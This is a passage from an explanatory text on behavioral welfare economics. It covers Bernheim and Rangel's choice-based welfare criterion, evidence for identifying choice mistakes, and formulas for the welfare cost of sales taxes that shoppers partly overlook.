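A common objection is that P* will often leave the options that matter unranked. Adding a situation to the domain can remove a ranking but can't create one where existing choices conflict. Asking Norman which of his two lunch choices he stands by doesn't help either, because his answer is another choice made at a particular hour. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if the domain covered every conceivable situation, choice might be almost useless as a guide.

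Bernheim replies that an economist who leaves a pair unranked is being honest about what they don't know. He also argues that the range can be narrow even when behavior depends heavily on the frame. In a study of pension defaults, Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov found that workers ordinarily act as if opting out were extremely costly. Most explanations of this behavior imply that the cost would look small under some other frame. But the cost reduces welfare only for workers who do opt out, who tend to act as if it is low. The results therefore change surprisingly little whether the economist counts the cost in full or heavily discounts it.

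Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested the objection more broadly. They applied two criteria that don't rely on a model of the choice process to standard laboratory and field datasets. The criteria typically left little doubt about which option to select from each menu. This is good evidence that inconsistent choices can still give precise guidance, though it doesn't show that the guidance is right.

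### Can the criterion be precise and wrong?

Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue that economists should judge welfare with a model of how people choose. Norma's fruit shows why this might be necessary. Suppose the plum is her favorite, but she overlooks it whenever there is a pear. P* still ranks the pear above the plum. Because she makes the same mistake every time, her choices contain no contradiction from which the economist could detect it.

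Other distortions only remove some of P*'s rankings. Suppose a diner reads down a list and orders the first dish that is good enough. If the salad and the sandwich are good enough but the soup is not, she orders whichever of the two is listed first. P* leaves the salad and the sandwich unranked and correctly puts both above the soup. So a bias tends to make P* less complete if it varies with the frame, but can make P* wrong if it operates under every frame.

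Bernheim replies that evidence strong enough to establish a model would also justify removing choices from the domain. If an economist knew that a person chooses carelessly from long menus but carefully from pairs, she could keep only the choices from pairs, and P* would then give the right ranking even if she didn't know what goes wrong with the long menus.

He also doubts that economists can often establish such a model. In one proposed by Manzini and Mariotti, a person first eliminates whole categories of options and then picks from the rest according to a preference. As with the cafeteria diner, another economist could swap the labels.

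The reply works only if some trustworthy choices remain. Suppose the economist excludes every menu on which Norma overlooks the plum. No accepted menu then contains both a pear and a plum, so nothing in the domain contradicts either ranking, and P* by definition ranks each fruit above the other. Accepting only choices from pairs is also risky, as Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge, because those choices can form a cycle.

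The economist therefore needs a frame under which Norma notices both fruits, perhaps because someone hands her one of each. Bernheim expects such frames usually exist. For a person who favors whatever comes first on a list, he suggests showing two options on a screen in positions that give neither an advantage.

Bernheim doubts that a supposed preference is real if no setting could ever reveal it. He imagines an economist who claims that Norman, who never orders salad, secretly prefers it but that habit stops him from ordering it. If nothing would ever get Norman to order a salad, Bernheim won't accept that he would be better off with one. This is a sensible safeguard against economists who invent preferences for other people. But finding a frame free of distortion still takes some knowledge of how people choose, so the framework reduces the need for a model of choice but doesn't remove it.

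### Counting how often a person chooses each way

Another approach is to find the single ranking that comes closest to a person's choices and treat the exceptions as errors. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) do this in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* with their swaps index. For each choice, they count the available options that a proposed ranking places above the one the person picked, since these would have to swap places with it to make the choice fit. They weight each count by how often the choice occurs, add up the results, and select the ranking with the lowest total.

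One of their examples shows that this ranking can contradict P*. In a version with made-up numbers, Norman chooses a drink on 100 days.

| Drinks available | Days | Norman's choice | Swaps if tea > coffee > juice | Swaps if coffee > juice > tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | 48 | Tea | 0 | 48 |
| Coffee, juice | 48 | Coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 2 | Coffee | 2 | 0 |
| Tea, juice | 2 | Juice | 2 | 0 |
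| Total | 100 | | 4 | 48 |

The ranking of tea, then coffee, then juice needs 4 swaps, fewer than any other ranking. But Norman never took tea when juice was available, so P* ranks juice above tea. Apesteguia and Ballester use all 100 days, including those when only one of these two drinks was available. P* compares tea and juice using only the 4 days when both were available.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true ranking if, for every pair of options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both. This condition holds in several models in which people have a stable ranking and make random errors. It can fail when people overlook options, since they may rarely notice a good one. Lu (2023) extends the result to ordinary consumer demand, where people choose quantities of goods, and finds that the condition needed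 there also holds in some models and fails in others.

Norman's record doesn't meet the condition, because he took juice twice and never took tea on the days when both were available. Those two choices could easily be chance. If he has a stable ranking and sometimes slips, the other 96 days are good evidence that he prefers tea to juice. If what he wants really depends on what else is available, those 96 days are weak evidence about this comparison. The swaps index therefore relies on there being a true ranking to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize that idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

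Counting choices also lets whoever sets the frame influence the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel warn that the most common frame may not be the one under which people choose best. Suppose Norman always takes the first drink on the list, and his canteen lists tea first on 90 days and coffee first on 10. The swaps index ranks tea above coffee. If the canteen switches to listing coffee first on 90 days and tea first on 10, the index ranks coffee above tea, although Norman has not changed. P* leaves the two drinks unranked in both cases.

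## What shows that a choice was a mistake?

P* can rank more options once an economist has excluded the choices that were mistakes. Many studies define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. Bernheim warns that this reasoning quickly becomes circular, because economists can infer true preferences only from the choices that weren't mistakes.

His solution starts with an example from his earlier work with Antonio Rangel. American visitors to London often look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Many get hurt, and some die. If you saw a visitor step in front of a bus, you would pull her back, and she would probably thank you. It is harder to say why her choice was a mistake without assuming that you know what she wanted. Calling the choice stupid doesn't show that it was a mistake, because an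 economist could say that about any choice she dislikes.

Bernheim argues that people usually call a choice a mistake when the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would choose differently from the same options without the misunderstanding. He calls the misunderstanding "characterization failure." The visitor acts as if the road is clear, but stays on the pavement when she notices the bus. An economist can establish both facts without deciding what the visitor ought to want.

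A choice was a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and would otherwise have chosen differently. Suppose Norma can take a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both boxes earlier, but she now wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow one. She likes bananas more than apples, so she takes the yellow box. If she also likes pears more than apples, she still got the box she prefers, and her choice wasn't a mistake. It was a mistake if she would take the red box after looking again. The economist needs to know only that she forgot about the pears and would otherwise have chosen the apples, not that she expected bananas.

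The phrase "given the information she had" separates mistakes from bad luck. If someone secretly swapped the fruit after Norma looked, she might end up with something she doesn't want, but her understanding would still fit everything she had seen.

### Which judgments can be wrong?

Norma can be wrong about what is in a box, but Bernheim sees no evidence that could show she is wrong to like apples. If she cares about fruit for its own sake, he calls her ranking of the fruits a direct judgment. Her choice between the boxes is an indirect judgment, because the boxes matter to her only for what is inside. If she ultimately wants a feeling, such as being full, her choice among fruits is an indirect judgment too, but she can still make it reliably if she knows what each fruit is like to eat.

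Bernheim uses this distinction to revise the premises of standard welfare economics. He still treats each person as the best judge of their own well-being, but only for direct judgments and for indirect judgments that rest on a correct understanding. He also keeps the premise that people try to benefit themselves when they choose, but drops the premise that stable preferences lie behind their judgments. People may weigh parts of their lives against each other only when they make a decision, and the weights may depend on the situation. Their choices can therefore still conflict after an economist has excluded every mistaken choice.

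Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, doubt that anyone could prove a person's aims are mistaken. Some people would say, for example, that a person who drinks a lot of soda cares too little about her health. An economist might show that she doesn't know the risks, doesn't think about them, or misunderstands what illness would do to her life, but these are all failures of understanding. If she knows all of this and still wants the soda, the economist has no further facts to offer her.

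That is a fair account of what evidence can do, but it means that no well-informed choice counts as a mistake under this method, however ruinous. The method will look too permissive to anyone who holds what Bernheim and Taubinsky call an objective theory of well-being, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

Conversely, a critic could argue that if human reasoning is faulty everywhere, no choice deserves deference, since nearly all the choices economists observe involve indirect judgments. Bernheim replies that behavioral research mostly finds problems in limited areas. If he were wrong about that, his premises would leave economists few choices to defer to.

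### Asking people what they understood

The simplest way to find a misunderstanding is to ask the person choosing a factual question. If Norma says before choosing that the yellow box contains bananas when it doesn't, the economist knows that she misunderstands her options.

What she says afterwards can also help show that she made a mistake, but regret alone is not enough. Suppose she opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the apples. She may have forgotten about the pears, or she may have wanted pears when she chose and changed her mind since. Treating her regret as proof of a mistake favors her later view over her earlier one without a reason. If she says that she forgot about the pears and would have taken the red box had she remembered, she has identified the misunderstanding and the choice she would have made without it.

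Factual questions can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the true odds. Suppose Norma would pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She may be underconfident, or she may have less use for money when she is celebrating. An economist asks what share of her science tests she has passed over the last three years. She says 70 percent, but the answer is 90 percent. After a reminder, she would pay $80. If further questions turn up no other errors, Bernheim would exclude the $60 valuation and keep the $80 one. At a price of $70, her faulty memory would then have cost her $10, because she would have turned down a security worth $80 to her. This assumes that the reminder only corrected a fact. If it also put her in a hopeful mood, $80 would be too high.

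The same approach helps with Fiona, who thinks tails is due after a run of heads. One difficulty was that she might simply enjoy winning on tails. Bernheim suggests renaming the two sides of the coin before every flip, without telling her which name belongs to which side. She can't tell which side is due, so her bets should no longer depend on earlier flips. The economist can use those bets to judge her welfare without modeling her beliefs.

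The main weakness of these tests is that people don't always use what they know. The visitor to London would, if asked, correctly say which side of the road the British drive on. Shoppers may be able to state the sales tax as they leave a store but not have thought of it at the shelf.

Bernheim and his co-authors measured how well such tests perform. In their main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices. In some, they chose between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $14 for sure or a 50 percent chance of $30. The certain sum was equally likely to be $1 more or $1 less than the gamble paid on average, so people who cared only about the average would take the certain sum half the time. Other choices looked similar but involved no risk. In these, the alternative to $14 was a certain payment of 0.5 × $30, so there was a right answer.

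Some participants filled in a table before each choice, listing the chance of every outcome and what it paid. They made errors in 11 percent of the tables for gambles. They took the certain sum over the gamble 75 percent of the time when their table was correct and 67 percent when it was wrong, so the test gives no reason to think that misunderstanding made them cautious. But Bernheim and colleagues also found that the tables missed a substantial share of the errors in the choices without risk. A person can list every payment correctly and still fail to work out which option is best. Some of the cautious choices may therefore be mistakes that the tables couldn't detect.

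Two broader tests did no better. One treats low confidence in a choice as a sign of error. The other looks for the same pattern of behavior in tasks that have a right answer. If people favor the plain sum even when there is no risk, their caution about gambles may also be an error. The two tests gave opposite results: the first counted a lack of caution as an error, while the second counted caution as one. When asked why they weren't confident, many people said they didn't know whether the gamble would pay off, which is no reason to think they chose badly. The matching pattern weakened sharply among people who understood that the tasks with a right answer involved no risk.

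A test that misses many mistakes can still be useful, because an economist can combine it with other tests. Bernheim and colleagues worry more about a test that labels good choices as mistakes, since a government might use it to overrule those choices.

### Evidence about how people decide

Economists can also study attention, memory and learning to find out when people overlook or misread things. Voters, for example, tend to favor candidates near the top of a ballot. Bernheim suggests that eye tracking might show that voters pay less attention to names further down, and a quiz might show that they can't recall those names. Together these results would suggest the voters were choosing from a shorter list than the one on the ballot.

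Bernheim and Rangel used this kind of evidence in 2004 to argue that some drug use is a mistake. A dopamine system in the brain learns which cues predict a reward. Addictive substances make this system malfunction and exaggerate the connection between the cue and the reward, so a smoker who sees a cigarette acts on a faulty forecast. That gives an economist a reason to exclude the choices people make when such cues are present and keep the choices they make elsewhere. Bernheim stresses that this argument doesn't show that people are mistaken whenever they give in to an immediate pleasure, because most pleasures don't make the brain's forecasts malfunction in this way.

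Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, compares this account with the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which a person can take up smoking as part of a consistent plan for her whole life, without making a mistake. Both accounts can predict the same smoking, response to an expected price rise and stated wish to quit. But they imply different signals in the brain, so measuring those signals could in principle tell them apart. Zhu finds that the existing evidence on young smokers doesn't do this, because it comes from animals and from people looking at cues, not from decisions to buy cigarettes.

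Zhu also argues that no measurement can establish whether a person's long-term aims or her wishes in the moment should define her welfare. This helps to explain why the addiction argument relies on a faulty forecast, since evidence can show that a forecast is wrong. A brain scan showing only that the sight of a cigarette makes someone want it more would not be evidence of an error.

### Options that are worse whatever happens

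Some choices look like mistakes because no reasonable preference could explain them. Suppose two health plans differ only in their price and their deductible, which is the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to pay. The first has a $1,000 deductible, and the second has a $500 deductible but costs $650 more a year. A patient who chooses the second plan saves at most $500 in medical bills, so she loses at least $150 whether she is healthy or ill. Economists say that the first plan dominates the second.

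In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm that offered many plans like this. Most chose a dominated plan, and the extra cost averaged 24 percent of the premium they paid. Neither a dislike of risk nor an expectation of illness can explain these choices. Experiments with hypothetical plans suggested that the employees didn't understand insurance well, which is the evidence of misunderstanding that Bernheim asks for.

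Without that evidence, the inference would depend on the economist having listed everything employees care about. Someone with no savings might pay $150 to avoid having to find $1,000 at short notice. If spreading her costs over the year counts as a benefit, her plan isn't dominated. The test also has a narrow range, because most choices that matter for policy are between options that each have some advantage.

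### What experts buy

When no option dominates, an economist can look at what well-informed people choose. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) compared purchases of national-brand headache pills with purchases of store-brand pills that have the same active ingredient. Pharmacists bought the national brand 9 percent of the time, and the average shopper bought it 26 percent of the time. This suggests that many shoppers would switch if they knew what pharmacists know.

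Pharmacists are useful here because they know the facts about pills, but this doesn't mean they have better taste. If they also want different things from other shoppers, their choices are a poor guide to whether those shoppers are making mistakes. A sommelier knows more about wine than most drinkers, but she may also have come to enjoy wines they dislike. Even for headache pills, the comparison shows that some shoppers are probably paying for nothing, but not which ones. One shopper may believe that the branded pill is stronger, while another knows it isn't but finds the familiar box reassuring.

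### Choices that people take back

An economist can avoid relying on experts by asking people to judge their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They began with six rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule is that if you pick a lottery from a menu of three, you should also pick it when one of the other two is removed. For each rule, participants decided whether the rule would determine their choice or they would make it themselves, and this decision could affect what they earned.

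Participants then made 33 choices that the researchers had selected because people often break the rules in them. In one example, a black lottery gives a 20 percent chance of $10, a gray one gives a 40 percent chance of $6, and a white one gives a 20 percent chance of $7. Someone who picks black from all three, but gray when white is missing, breaks the rule about menus. The researchers showed participants each such conflict beside the rule they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

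About 85 percent of participants accepted each rule. Only about 10 percent accepted rules that said the opposite, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. Yet those who accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who didn't accept it broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When people saw a conflict between a rule and their lottery choices, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict in place in 37 percent.

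Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistakes by the participants' own standards. This is better evidence than an economist's opinion that people ought to be consistent, because the participants were free to keep their choices. Such mistakes also go beyond characterization failure as Bernheim defines it, since a participant may understand every lottery perfectly and still fail to notice what her choices imply together.

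The rule by itself doesn't show which choice was wrong. The person in the example could satisfy it by switching to black when white is missing or by switching to gray when all three are there. Her revision decides between them, so it matters how she came to make it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the concern that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching", since participants learn about a principle or face their own inconsistency before they revise. The same concern applies to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), which showed people inconsistencies in their hypothetical choices and invited them to reconsider. Some people may revise because they see an error, and others because they don't like to look inconsistent. But participants left the inconsistency unresolved in 37 percent of cases, which suggests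 that the pressure to be consistent was limited.

### Warning signs

Often an economist has no test of understanding, no dominated option and no expert to consult. Beshears and colleagues list circumstances in which choices are more likely to depart from what is good for a person. These include passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and decisions whose costs and benefits arrive at different times.

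Defaults, complexity and inexperience are all plausible signs of a mistake. An employee who stays with a default may never have considered the alternative. Someone comparing dozens of plans may resort to a crude shortcut, and someone buying a first home can't draw on earlier purchases. But people also accept defaults they would have picked anyway, and they make some complicated decisions well. Economists can use these signs to decide where to look for mistakes. If they excluded every choice with such a sign, they would have to ignore most of what people decide about housing, health and retirement.

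Experience also doesn't always correct people's mistakes about their tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who learns her tastes from how much she enjoys what she consumes. Suppose coffee is really worth $4 to Norma and cake $3, but she thinks coffee is worth $2 and cake $5. If she always has them together, she expects $7 of enjoyment and on average gets $7, so she can go on undervaluing coffee for years. She would soon learn her mistake if she had each on its own. A company that chooses which products people try together can therefore slow their learning or speed it up. The number of times someone has bought a product also doesn't show how well she knows what it is worth to her.

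### Letting people choose how to choose

Asking Norman which of his two lunches he stands by only adds another choice made at a particular hour. Asking him which hour he would rather decide at has the same problem because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, a decision between two choice situations is itself a choice situation. Its menu contains everything on the two original menus, and its frame includes the way he now has to decide.

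Suppose Norman knows how his appetite affects him. At one o'clock he wants the salad, so he asks to order right away. At four he wants the sandwich, so he says that four is the right time to decide. Asking him when to decide leads to the same conflict as asking him what to eat. Even if he gave the same answer at both hours, he could be wrong about which situation serves him better, like the gambler who stays with the old coin because she thinks its next flip is easier to predict. His answer is useful if he can point to something he misunderstood at one of the two hours, but then the evidence of a mistake is the misunderstanding rather than his view about when to decide.

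How often a person makes a choice doesn't show whether it was a mistake either, since the most common frame may not be the one under which she chooses best. If a visitor who has just arrived in London looks the wrong way and steps into traffic at nine crossings out of ten, going by her most frequent choice would mean treating stepping into traffic as her preference.

### What a lesson in compound interest changed

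Working out what a loan will cost or a savings account will pay usually takes some arithmetic with interest rates. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) used such calculations to measure the dollar cost of a misunderstanding and to test whether education reduces it.

One method compares two descriptions of the same asset. In an example from Bernheim, the first description is $10 invested for 15 days at 6 percent a day, compounded daily, and the second is a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are worth the same apart from rounding, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97. Someone who forgets that interest earns interest would add 60 cents a day and expect only $19 from the first description.

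Suppose Norman would pay up to $18 for the promise of $24 but only $14 for the asset that pays compound interest. The two descriptions might lead him to think about the money in different ways, so the gap alone doesn't prove a mistake. Bernheim would therefore test whether Norman understands compound interest. If Norman fails, the economist has a reason to exclude his choices about the compound asset and keep his choices about the promise of $24.

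On that basis, the compound asset is worth $18 to him. He is right to buy it if it costs less than $14 and to refuse it if it costs more than $18, so he makes a mistake only at prices in between. At a price just over $14, he turns down a gain of almost $4, which is the most his misunderstanding can cost him.

His average loss depends on which prices he is likely to face. If every price from $0 to $24 is equally likely, one price in six falls between $14 and $18, and the average loss at those prices is $2. His expected loss is therefore about $0.33. The general formula is

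expected loss = (r_s − r_c)² ÷ (2 × 24),

where r_s is what he would pay for the simply described asset and r_c is what he would pay for the complex one. Because the gap enters as a square, doubling it makes the expected loss four times as large. The formula gives the same result if he overvalues the compound asset by $4, since he would then overpay at some prices.

In one experiment, people took a lesson on compound interest that closely followed a popular book on investing. The lesson didn't improve the average quality of their decisions, although they did better on a test of the subject and were willing to pay more for assets that earn compound interest. Those two changes alone would have suggested that the lesson worked, since people usually underestimate compounding.

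Suppose Norman would pay $14 for the compound asset and Norma would pay $18, and the plain version is worth $18 to both. A rousing lesson makes each of them willing to pay $4 more. Norman now values the asset correctly, but Norma, who did so before the lesson, now overvalues it by $4. Ambuehl and colleagues found that the lesson raised valuations generally, including those of people who already valued the assets too highly.

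They then tested two partial versions of the lesson. One kept little but the rhetoric, such as a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. It raised valuations about as much as the full lesson did but barely affected test scores. The other kept the explanations without the rhetoric. It raised test scores about as much as the full lesson but did little to change what people would pay. The full lesson had therefore taught people how compounding works and made them keener on it, but the learning wasn't what changed their decisions.

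A lesson with practice problems and individual feedback improved decisions, but it looked about as good as the lesson without them on test scores and average valuations. An evaluator who relied on those two measures would have seen little reason to pay for the practice and feedback.

These results use people's choices about the plain asset as the standard, but those choices may contain errors too. For example, Norman may think there is only a 75 percent chance that the experimenters will pay him, when in fact they always do. His doubt then lowers both his valuations by about a quarter. Without it, he would pay $24 for the plain version and about $18.67 for the compound one, so his misunderstanding could cost him up to $5.33 instead of $4. Ambuehl and colleagues show that a range of other biases also scale the measured loss up or down, at least approximately. The dollar figure may then be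 wrong, but the comparison between two lessons still holds because the same factor applies to both.

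## How is the harm of a tax computed when buyers misperceive it?

Once economists have decided which choices to trust, they can use those choices to measure the harm done by the others. They have developed this method most fully for sales taxes. The deadweight loss in the coffee example came from Norma's demand curve, but that calculation is wrong if the cashier adds the tax at the till and Norma looks only at the shelf price.

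### A measurable response in place of a full model

A sufficient statistic is a measurable quantity that lets an economist compute the harm of a tax without estimating most other features of the market, such as what each buyer wants and what each good costs to make.

*Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (Chetty, 2008) traces the idea to a formula that Arnold Harberger popularized in 1964. Suppose a bottle of shampoo costs $10 to make and sells for $10, and shoppers buy 40 fewer bottles for every dollar added to the price. A $1 tax that shoppers can see on the shelf reduces sales by 40 bottles. Shoppers valued those bottles at between $10 and $11, so each lost sale loses 50 cents of value on average, and the deadweight loss is $20. If b is the number of sales lost per dollar of tax and t is the tax, the deadweight loss is ½ × b × t².

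This calculation requires b but no theory of why people want shampoo. Many combinations of tastes could produce the same fall in sales, and the calculation gives $20 for all of them. The shortcut works because an attentive shopper's last bottle is worth exactly what she pays for it, so buying slightly less barely affects her welfare. But the government loses the tax on every bottle she gives up.

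Chetty recommends the sufficient-statistics approach to behavioral economists because it can work even when they don't know why people make mistakes. He also calls it a "black box," because an economist who never estimates the full model may not discover that it is inconsistent with the data. Kleven's *Sufficient Statistics Revisited* (2020) adds that the usual formulas assume a small policy change, no distortions other than those from government policy, and restrictions on people's preferences and circumstances. In Kleven's view, anyone who applies such a formula in practice is using a structural model. Harberger's formula needs a correction when buyers are inattentive, because inattention is a distortion that doesn't come from government policy.

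### How much of the tax do shoppers notice?

The correction uses the attention weight, θ, which is the fraction of a tax that a buyer responds to. If a $1 tax reduces her purchases as much as a 25-cent price increase would, θ is 0.25. Economists estimate θ by dividing the response to a $1 tax by the response to a $1 price increase.

For *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft ran an experiment at a supermarket in Northern California where the shelf prices left out a 7.375 percent sales tax. For three weeks in 2006, they added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. The amount shoppers had to pay stayed the same. If shoppers had already been taking the tax into account, they would have learned nothing new from the tags.

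Weekly sales fell by an average of 1.30 units in each category of tagged products, while sales of other toiletries in the store rose by 0.84 units. The same comparison at two similar stores without the new tags showed almost no difference. After adjusting for this, Chetty and colleagues found that the tags had reduced sales by 2.20 units from a base of 29, or 7.6 percent. They estimated that a price rise the size of the tax would have reduced sales by about 11.7 percent. Displaying the tax therefore had about 65 percent of the effect of a price rise, which suggests that shoppers had already been responding to the tax about 35 percent as much as to an equal price rise, giving a θ of 0.35.

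But the 750 new tags might have put shoppers off for some other reason, so Chetty and colleagues also studied beer, using American state records from 1970 to 2003. States charge an excise tax on beer, which is included in the posted price. Most also charge a sales tax, which is added at the register. On average, their estimates implied that beer consumption fell by 0.84 percent when the excise tax raised the total price by 1 percent, but by only 0.03 percent when the sales tax did. Sales taxes also apply to many other goods, so they give people less reason to switch away from beer. Adjusting for this raises the smaller figure to 0.05 percent and gives a θ of 0.06.

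The beer data are good evidence that people respond less to the sales tax, but they don't show precisely how much less. In the simplest version of the comparison, θ would be nearly 0.4. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018) calculate an approximate standard error of 0.67 for the beer estimate and 0.18 for the supermarket one.

### The loss when buyers act on part of the tax

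Suppose θ is 0.25 for every shampoo buyer, and the cashier adds the $1 tax. They act as if the tax were 25 cents, so sales fall by 10 bottles instead of 40. Those 10 bottles were worth between $10.00 and $10.25 to the people who gave them up, so each lost sale destroys 12.5 cents of surplus on average, and the deadweight loss is $1.25.

In general, sales fall by b × θt, and each lost sale destroys ½ × θt on average. Multiplying the two gives

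deadweight loss = ½ × b × θ² × t².

The attention weight enters as a square because inattention reduces both the number of lost sales and the average value of each one.

Harberger's formula, applied to the 10-bottle drop in sales caused by the tax, gives a loss of $5. Chetty and colleagues' formula multiplies this by θ, which gives $1.25. An economist who overlooked inattention could stop at $5, or could get $20 by using the response to prices instead of the response to the tax.

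Inattention can hurt shoppers even when the deadweight loss is small. Thirty bottles go to people who pay $11 but value them at only $10.25 to $11. They lose 37.5 cents per bottle on average, or $11.25 in total. Deadweight loss doesn't show this because it also counts the $30 in tax that the government collects on the same bottles. If everyone noticed the tax, these shoppers would be $11.25 better off and the government would be $30 worse off. Whether inattention benefits the shoppers overall depends on what the government does with the money.

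The formula's most important assumption is that people's choices reveal their normative preferences when the shelf price includes the tax. If an advertisement has misled shoppers about what the shampoo does, their response to its price is a poor guide to what they lose by not buying it. Chetty and colleagues also assume that a tax affects welfare only through what people end up consuming, which leaves out the effort of working out the tax.

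In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the way a store displays the tax is a frame, and Chetty and colleagues treat the choices people make when the tax is hidden as outside the welfare-relevant domain. Excluding these choices gives them a single figure for the loss, where P* might give only a range. The exclusion is plausible because a shopper who leaves out the tax acts on the wrong price, although she may have decided that working out such a small sum isn't worth the effort. Chetty and colleagues don't need to know whether she forgot the tax, rounded it down or had the rate wrong, because θ captures the effect on her purchases in each case.

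The simple version of the formula also takes for granted that:

- the tax is small, or demand falls by the same amount for each extra dollar;
- the price before tax stays the same;
- no other tax or distortion affects the market;
- all buyers have the same θ;
- there are no income effects.

### Harm from a tax that changes no purchases

If shoppers ignore a tax completely, θ is zero and so is the deadweight loss in the formula. This is reasonable for shampoo, because losing a dollar hardly affects how much shampoo a person should buy, but less reasonable for a car. Chetty and colleagues describe a buyer who overlooks the tax on a car, chooses the same model as before and then has to cut back on food.

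Suppose Norma has $100 to spend on clothes and food, which both cost $1 a unit. Her welfare is the square root of the product of the two quantities, so she does best with equal amounts and buys 50 units of each. The government then taxes clothes at 40 cents a unit, which the cashier adds at the till. Norma doesn't notice the tax, so she still buys 50 units of clothes, which now cost her $70, and has only $30 left for food.

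The tax has raised $20 without changing how many clothes she buys. If the government had sent her a bill for $20 instead, she would have bought 40 units of each, which she would have liked better than 50 and 30. The bill would have left her with $80, but with no tax she would need $77.46 to be as well off as she is under the hidden tax. The hidden tax therefore wastes about $2.54.

The size of the loss depends on how she makes up the shortfall. If she noticed she was short of money and bought fewer clothes the next month, she would end up closer to the even split she prefers. The problem is most serious for expensive things that people rarely buy, because they have fewer chances to adjust.

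A visible tax on clothes has the opposite problem. To raise $20, it would have to be about 67 cents a unit, and Norma would then buy 30 units of clothes and 50 of food. Goldin (2015), in *Optimal tax salience*, shows that a government can avoid both losses by combining a visible tax with a hidden one. In this example, it would add 25 cents to the shelf price and 25 cents at the till. Norma sees a price of $1.25 and buys 40 units of clothes. She pays $60 for them and has $40 left for food, as if she had received the bill.

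This works only if she keeps overlooking the second 25 cents. Goldin warns that people may become more attentive as governments rely more on hidden taxes. He also notes that exploiting people's biases raises concerns about political transparency, which his calculation leaves out.

### Who bears a tax that buyers overlook

So far the price before tax has stayed the same. In many markets, sellers respond to a tax by cutting their prices, so they bear part of it. Buyers' inattention to the tax reduces the pressure on sellers to cut prices.

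Suppose that each dollar off the price of shampoo makes shoppers buy 40 more bottles and producers supply 40 fewer. If everyone notices a new $1 tax, producers have 40 bottles too many at the old price. A price cut of 50 cents clears the surplus, because shoppers buy 20 more and producers make 20 fewer. Buyers and sellers then each bear 50 cents of the tax. If θ is 0.25, shoppers respond to the tax only a quarter as much, so the surplus is 10 bottles and a cut of 12.5 cents clears it. Buyers then bear 87.5 cents. If buyers ignored the tax completely, there would be no surplus, and they would bear the full dollar.

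Inattentive buyers differ from buyers who care little about price, even if both respond equally little to a tax. Chetty and colleagues compare two markets where supply responds only slightly to price and a tax that raises the total price by 1 percent reduces demand by 0.3 percent before sellers adjust their prices. In the first, buyers notice the whole tax but aren't very sensitive to price, and sellers bear 75 percent of a small tax. In the second, buyers are over three times as sensitive to price but have a θ of 0.3, meaning they respond to a tax only 30 percent as much as to an equal price increase, and sellers bear only 27 percent. Sellers bear less in the second market because a small price cut is enough to bring back buyers who are sensitive to price.

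Chetty and colleagues find that, contrary to standard theory, how much of a tax buyers and sellers each bear can depend on which of them the law requires to pay it. A tax on sellers usually becomes part of the posted price, where buyers notice it, so sellers tend to bear more of it than they would if the cashier added the same tax at the till.

### When some buyers notice more than others

An average θ of 0.25 could mean that every shopper notices a quarter of the tax, or that a quarter of shoppers notice all of it and the rest notice none. Shampoo sales fall by 10 bottles in both cases, but the deadweight loss is different.

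If everyone has a θ of 0.25, the loss is $1.25, as before. In the other case, the attentive quarter of shoppers account for all 10 lost sales. The bottles they give up were worth between $10 and $11 to them, so each lost sale destroys 50 cents of value on average, and the loss is $5. If everyone noticed the whole tax, the loss would be $20.

The extra loss arises because the shampoo no longer goes to the people who value it most. An attentive shopper who values a bottle at $10.90 doesn't buy it, while an inattentive one who values it at $10.10 does. When everyone has the same θ, the people who stop buying are always those who value the shampoo least. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones show that, for a small tax and a constant price before tax, the formula becomes

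deadweight loss = ½ × b × t² × (average θ squared + variance of θ),

where the average and variance are those of shoppers who are close to indifferent about buying. In the example, the variance is 0.1875, which accounts for $3.75 of the $5.

This part of the loss remains even if the tax doesn't change total sales, although under the standard analysis such a tax would cause no loss. Suppose producers can't change how much shampoo they supply. The price before tax falls by 25 cents, so attentive shoppers now pay 75 cents more than before, while the others think they are paying 25 cents less. The attentive shoppers buy 7.5 fewer bottles and the others buy 7.5 more. On average, those bottles are worth 50 cents less to the shoppers who now buy them than to the attentive shoppers who no longer do, so the loss is still $3.75.

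Market sales can't reveal this variation, because different combinations of θ can produce the same total demand. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones therefore compared individuals' decisions with and without a tax. They recruited 2,998 online shoppers from the 45 American states with sales taxes and asked for the highest tag price at which they would buy each of 20 household products. One group faced no tax, another the usual sales tax in their city, and a third triple that tax. Everyone then answered again for the same products without tax.

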